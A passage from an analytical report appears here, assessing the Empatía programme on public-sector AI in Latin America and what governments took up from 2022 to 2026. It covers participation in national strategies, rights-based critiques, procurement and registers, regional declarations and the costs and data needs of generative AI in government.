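The report's conclusion goes further, stating as fact that AI will arrive in the region's public sector "sooner or later" and to its full extent. The general trend supports the first part of this claim. In a more recent presentation, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) says that governments in the region increasingly use AI, including to detect school absenteeism and to select people for social protection. But the spread of AI doesn't mean that any particular agency has to adopt any particular system. A welfare ministry, for example, can still decide that software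 should not choose who gets a benefit.

Scrollini and colleagues ask countries, whatever their priority, to adopt principles of ethics, human rights, inclusion and non-discrimination, so that AI serves the common good. They don't explain what an official should do when a useful system falls short of one of these principles. For example, if one of ProsperIA's health calculators turned out to be less accurate for some groups, non-discrimination might mean withdrawing it, fixing it or warning users.

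### Starting from rights

Derechos Digitales, founded in 2005, defends human rights in the digital environment, according to its *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, its researchers Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) examined how much say people had in the national AI strategies of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. IDRC funded this study too.

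Hernández and colleagues argue that AI can affect people's rights and widen social gaps, and that governments should analyse these problems before fully incorporating AI into public services. They see public participation partly as a counterweight to government power. To measure participation, they used six criteria, including whether the consultation was accessible, who took part, and whether people could trace what became of their comments. They asked people who had taken part in each country to fill in a grid, and added information from official documents. They seem to have had few informants; for Colombia, the acknowledgements name only one university group.

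The study mainly found that governments had opened basic channels for comments, such as online platforms and email, but had not given citizens real influence over decisions. Marginalised groups and people with disabilities were poorly represented, and it was hard to find out which comments a government had accepted or why. Hernández and colleagues recommend involving people from the design stage, adding offline channels, and giving reasons for accepting or rejecting comments.

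In Chile, more than 5,300 people attended 15 meetings about the national AI policy, and over 200 people and organisations responded to the formal consultation, according to Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). The government says it analysed the responses in depth, but neither that statement nor the numbers show whether a particular comment changed anything.

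Scrollini and colleagues largely agree about participation. They also write that opening a consultation is not enough without transparency, accountability and follow-up, and they recommend that countries without a strategy study the criticisms of the consultations in Chile, Brazil and Argentina. The disagreement is more about data and about whether to use AI at all. Empatía saw poor data as the biggest obstacle to most projects and better data as the remedy. Derechos Digitales (2025) stresses that producing data is not neutral, citing a Chilean system for predicting urban crime. Police records partly reflect where officers patrol and who reports crimes, so even perfectly standardised records could still send more police to the same neighbourhoods.

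ILDA could fairly reply that it knows this, since in the Paris Peace Forum profile it describes data as political and human as well as technical. It could also point out that public bodies are already buying these systems, and that rights groups need information about them to challenge them. A register and open procurement records would provide that information. Derechos Digitales' *The Multiple Paths to Crafting a Situated AI* doesn't reject the technology either, since it calls for tools that "directly meet the demands of our environments".

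The best rights-based answer is that registers and audits usually come after someone has decided to use the system. By then the agency has spent the money and has a reason to defend its choice. People who might lose a benefit or attract police attention should have a say earlier, while rejecting the system is still practical.

How much this matters depends on the system. Uruguay's tool for finding water intakes in aerial photographs needs good data and someone to maintain it, and a long public debate about whether to build it would add little. For software that selects people for benefits or predicts crime, it is better to consider first whether to build it at all, as the rights-based approach does. Empatía's recommendations would be stronger if they included a step at which a government could decide not to go ahead.

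## From pilot projects to advocacy, and what governments took up (2022–2026)

In November 2022, a year after the policy report came out, the Paris Peace Forum chose Empatía for its Scale-up programme. IDRC says the programme offered a year of tailored support in 2023 but no money. The forum also chose the Global Index on Responsible AI, another IDRC-supported project, whose organisers planned to measure progress towards responsible AI in more than 120 countries. IDRC does not give the forum's reasons, so the choice is weak evidence of how well Empatía's seven tools worked.

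ILDA's tally on the Paris Peace Forum website lists solutions in five countries, more than 50 decision-makers trained and eight reports. It doesn't settle that question either, because it doesn't count the people using a tool or the policies a government changed. It also includes one country fewer than Cervantes and colleagues list, perhaps because ILDA left out one whose tool was unfinished.

ILDA also announced a second edition, which would test AI and document its effects on "diverse and non-traditional communities". ILDA didn't define "non-traditional", but the plan addressed a gap, because the people the first seven tools were meant to help had rarely taken part in designing or assessing them.

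### EmpatIA 2

The second phase was quite different from the first. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, ILDA presented it as a pilot "advocacy model" to help Latin American organisations take part in global decisions about regulating AI. According to the Paris Peace Forum's one-page profile, *EmpatIA 2* (2025), ILDA would build a coalition, do research to support it, and work towards a common agenda and action plan.

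ILDA explained that the first phase had revealed a lack of progress on AI regulation in the region and the potential of collaborative projects. The lack of progress is a reason to take up advocacy, but the potential of collaborative projects is just as good a reason to run more pilots. ILDA doesn't mention what happened to the pilots it had planned with communities.

The summit illustrated the problem EmpatIA 2 was trying to solve. It ended with a non-binding declaration, and critics complained that the negotiators had not consulted civil society or academics beforehand, according to TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*. Twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries signed, including Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Argentina, but Paraguay did not.

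Civil society has had similar trouble in national debates on AI laws and policies. *De la Red a los algoritmos*, a summary from LACNIC, the region's internet address registry, covers these debates in Brazil, Chile and Colombia. It finds that governments and companies dominate them and that people often can't trace what became of their comments, as Hernández and colleagues also found.

It is less clear whether global forums are the best place to press for change. A small country has little influence over a large AI company, so international rules could achieve things that its own laws can't. But a ministry in Asunción or Quito decides for itself whether to buy software that selects people for benefits, and improving the wording of a summit declaration might never affect that decision. ILDA also hoped to influence regional policy, but gave no examples.

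Little else is known about EmpatIA 2. ILDA's profile names no members or funders and lists no publications, and no later trace of the coalition has turned up. ILDA may have continued the work under another name or with little publicity, or the model may never have got past the pilot stage.

### The 2026 position paper

In June 2026 Globethics, an ethics organisation, did much of what ILDA had proposed. It brought together civil-society groups and universities to write a joint position for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to open in Geneva on 6 July. More than 20 organisations joined an online meeting on 19 June, and a session in Santo Domingo followed on 24 June, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

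Thirty organisations contributed to the resulting paper, Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), and 18 endorsed the final version. Neither ILDA nor Centro Latam Digital is among the 18. ILDA's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it had left the field or disagreed with the paper. Derechos Digitales isn't on the list either, and ILDA could have contributed without endorsing, since Globethics doesn't name all 30 contributors. Still, EmpatIA 2 was meant to build this kind of coalition, and ILDA had no visible part in it.

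The paper shares several of Empatía's recommendations, including independent audits and public registers of the AI systems that governments use. It goes further by calling for binding rules and for bans on some uses, such as predictive policing based on profiling. It also recommends that governments assess a system's effects on human rights before using it and have the power to withdraw it afterwards. Its 33 detailed recommendations would be even harder for a small government to act on in full than those in Empatía's report.

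### Who used Empatía's work

Chile's environmental regulator, Argentina's space agency, Uruguay's water authority and Criminal Court No. 10 in Buenos Aires took part in Empatía and have the strongest claim among public bodies to have used it. Some also changed how they worked. Uruguay's water authority, for example, rewrote its data-collection guidelines. Some Brazilian municipalities also asked for the gazette tools.

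The clearest case outside the programme is the report by the OECD and CAF, neither of which funded Empatía. It describes the air-pollution projects in Chile and Argentina and cites pages on Empatía's website for both. According to the report, the Chilean model was meant to help the regulator take preventive measures, such as public alerts. The Argentine team planned to use a random forest, a model that averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the data, such as whether a satellite reading is above a certain level, to estimate the amount of particles near the ground. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one tree's mistakes.

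The OECD and CAF give no results for either project. One of their sources on the Chilean model is a trade-press article from August 2020 about the team winning its funding, before there was anything to evaluate. They still treat the region's efforts on air pollution as a sign of "solid progress" towards the UN's development goals. Their report is evidence that people outside the programme had noticed the projects, but not that the models worked.

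UNESCO's toolkit for judges, which covers the Buenos Aires anonymisation software, is another example of outside use of the programme's work. fAIr LAC's entry on the same software is weaker evidence of outside use because fAIr LAC belongs to the IDB, which helped fund Empatía.

All of these sources cite Empatía's tools. No known government document cites its policy recommendations, nor does any known text from Red GEALC, the network of digital-government officials that the organisers thanked in 2021. Officials often use advice without citing it, and some of the 50 or more people who attended the training may have written policy since. But ILDA hasn't published the attendees' names or countries, so nobody outside the programme can check.

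### Registers and procurement

Several governments have since taken steps similar to those Empatía recommended. This is weak evidence that Empatía influenced them, because many organisations were giving similar advice at the time. For instance, Globethics lists the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles among the texts its position paper draws on.

Governments seem to have made limited progress on algorithm registers, since civil-society groups were still asking them to create official ones in 2026. Researchers at Universidad de los Andes have compiled a regional list.

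Chile was trying to improve how it bought technology at about the time Empatía's recommendations came out. The OECD and CAF cite Chile's directive on innovation in public procurement as an example in their report. The OECD approved that report in January 2022, only two months after Scrollini and colleagues published theirs, so the directive probably predates Empatía's recommendations. A directive on innovation also wouldn't necessarily require AI suppliers to prove that their systems work, which was the more useful part of Empatía's advice.

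The Dominican Republic is a closer match. In June, Fernández (2026) reported in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* that the government would soon issue an ethics code by decree, with rules on how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. But the country had hosted none of the seven projects and wasn't among the eleven in Empatía's overview. The government announced the code at a regional summit that UNESCO helped organise, so UNESCO is a likelier influence.

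The IDB's current advice, *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* (Martorell and Porrúa, 2026), recommends clear national strategies, better data, committees to oversee AI and training for officials. Its sections on governance, data and staff refer to the OECD, the G7 and UNESCO but not to Empatía.

Scrollini and colleagues wanted oversight bodies that included civil society and companies. Martorell and Porrúa instead propose committees of several ministries and would bring in outsiders mainly when governments are drafting policy. A committee of officials could probably decide faster, but it would have less reason to question a project that one of its own ministries wanted.

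The other difference is over how strictly to apply principles such as transparency and non-discrimination. Martorell and Porrúa argue that demanding full compliance from the start could block useful systems, especially in countries with little technical capacity. They would let the committee weigh each case and add safeguards, such as human review or regular audits. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives out opening hours, but riskier for decisions about benefits or policing, because a government that lacks the capacity to meet the principles may also be unable to notice when a system is harming people.

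### Regional declarations

Regional coordination has changed more than anything else on Empatía's list. In 2021 Scrollini and colleagues found no common direction. Since then the region's governments have held ministerial summits on AI ethics and issued declarations in Santiago (2023), Montevideo (2024) and Santo Domingo (2026). Twenty countries also agreed on a regional plan that includes a new expert group on disinformation, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

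At the Santo Domingo summit, governments approved a new roadmap along with the declaration. The Dominican Republic took over as chair of the regional working group on AI for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A standing group with a rotating chair is an advance on 2021 because it makes someone responsible for following up between summits.

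Empatía had called for roughly this, but so had the OECD and CAF. CAF, which organised the Santo Domingo summit with UNESCO and the Dominican government's technology office, was in a much better position to make it happen. Empatía's organisers might have helped to spread the idea among officials, but there is no record of this.

Other groups of countries have been making their own plans:

- Red GEALC brought together more than 20 countries in 2026, with the ethical use of AI among the regional priorities, according to Acento's *República Dominicana reúne a más de 20 países* (2026).
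- In November the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain, launched an AI alliance and issued a declaration in Madrid. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).
- In December 24 countries meeting in São Paulo approved eLAC2028, a digital agenda backed by the UN's economic commission for the region, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026).

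Scrollini and colleagues had complained that the groups working on AI seemed uncoordinated, and there now appear to be more of them. A small country's digital agency could easily spend much of its year preparing for these meetings. Globethics asks governments to align their work with eLAC to avoid duplicated effort. Argentina's and Paraguay's decision also shows that agreement depends on who is in office. Together, the two countries had hosted three of Empatía's seven projects.

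### Public-sector AI in 2025 and 2026

The region's governments have continued to adopt AI, though unevenly. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, which Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) coordinated for the UN's economic commission and Chile's national AI centre, covers 19 countries. In the scores that Martorell and Porrúa reproduce, only Chile (70.6), Brazil (67.4) and Uruguay (62.3) count as "pioneers". All three hosted Empatía projects, but they also had AI strategies by 2021, so there is little reason to credit the programme with their scores. Paraguay, which also hosted a project, scored 31.2.

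The index is also relevant to two of the disagreements from 2021. Bolivia, where Scrollini and colleagues saw great advances, came second to last with a score of 26.1, which is consistent with the OECD and CAF's lower opinion. Costa Rica, which Scrollini and colleagues had described as making no effort towards a strategy, came fifth. It may have progressed quickly after 2021, or been further along at the time than they thought.

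Martorell and Porrúa take the phrase "mucho plan y poca acción" ("a lot of planning and little action") from the index. Several countries have national strategies, but only a minority have provided money or detailed plans to carry them out. The OECD and CAF found much the same gap in 2022.

Most of Empatía's teams built a tool for one job, such as finding water intakes in aerial photographs. The owner of that tool can test it on photographs with known answers and count the mistakes. Governments are now also considering generative AI, which writes text in response to almost any request. A government assistant that uses it might get questions about taxes, passports and school places, so no test set can cover everything people will ask.

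Martorell and Porrúa are particularly concerned about models inventing facts. They recommend human review before any final decision, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches official documents and gives the relevant passages to the model to use in its answer. Retrieval makes errors less likely, but the model can still misread a passage or use the wrong one.

Control is another difference. Many of the strongest models belong to foreign companies, and a ministry that uses one over the internet may be sending citizens' questions outside its jurisdiction. In its account of a forum held with CAF, the UN Development Programme (PNUD, 2026) warns that processing data outside the region and having little computing power at home could lead to a new "digital extractivism". An agency can avoid some of this by running an open model on its own machines, much as the Buenos Aires court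 does with AymurAI.

The costs also differ, because a small model is fairly cheap to run once built, whereas a large language model needs a lot of computing for every answer. An assistant that answered ten million questions a year at two US cents each would cost $200,000 a year, and the bill would grow as more people used it. Empatía's teams had struggled to find money for maintenance, and a successful chatbot could make that problem worse.

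Many projects never get that far. Martorell and Porrúa cite an OECD estimate that more than 80% of public-sector AI projects fail, twice the rate for other projects. The figure depends heavily on what counts as failure, and some pilots should end once they show that an idea doesn't work. But the causes Martorell and Porrúa describe are familiar from Empatía, including tools that nobody connects to the agency's daily work and a lack of skills.

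Poor data is still a major obstacle. Martorell and Porrúa write that government data is split among agencies that don't share it, and warn that incomplete, outdated or biased records make AI unreliable. Drawing on the index, Globethics reports that the region has plenty of data but that much of it is hard to get because governments don't open or standardise it enough. Empatía's teams reported much the same in 2021.

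Generative AI changes where data problems appear. A general model can already read Spanish, so a court that wants to anonymise rulings may need far fewer hand-marked examples than in 2020. But an assistant that relies on official documents needs those documents to be accurate. If a ministry's website still shows last year's benefit rates, the assistant will probably repeat them.
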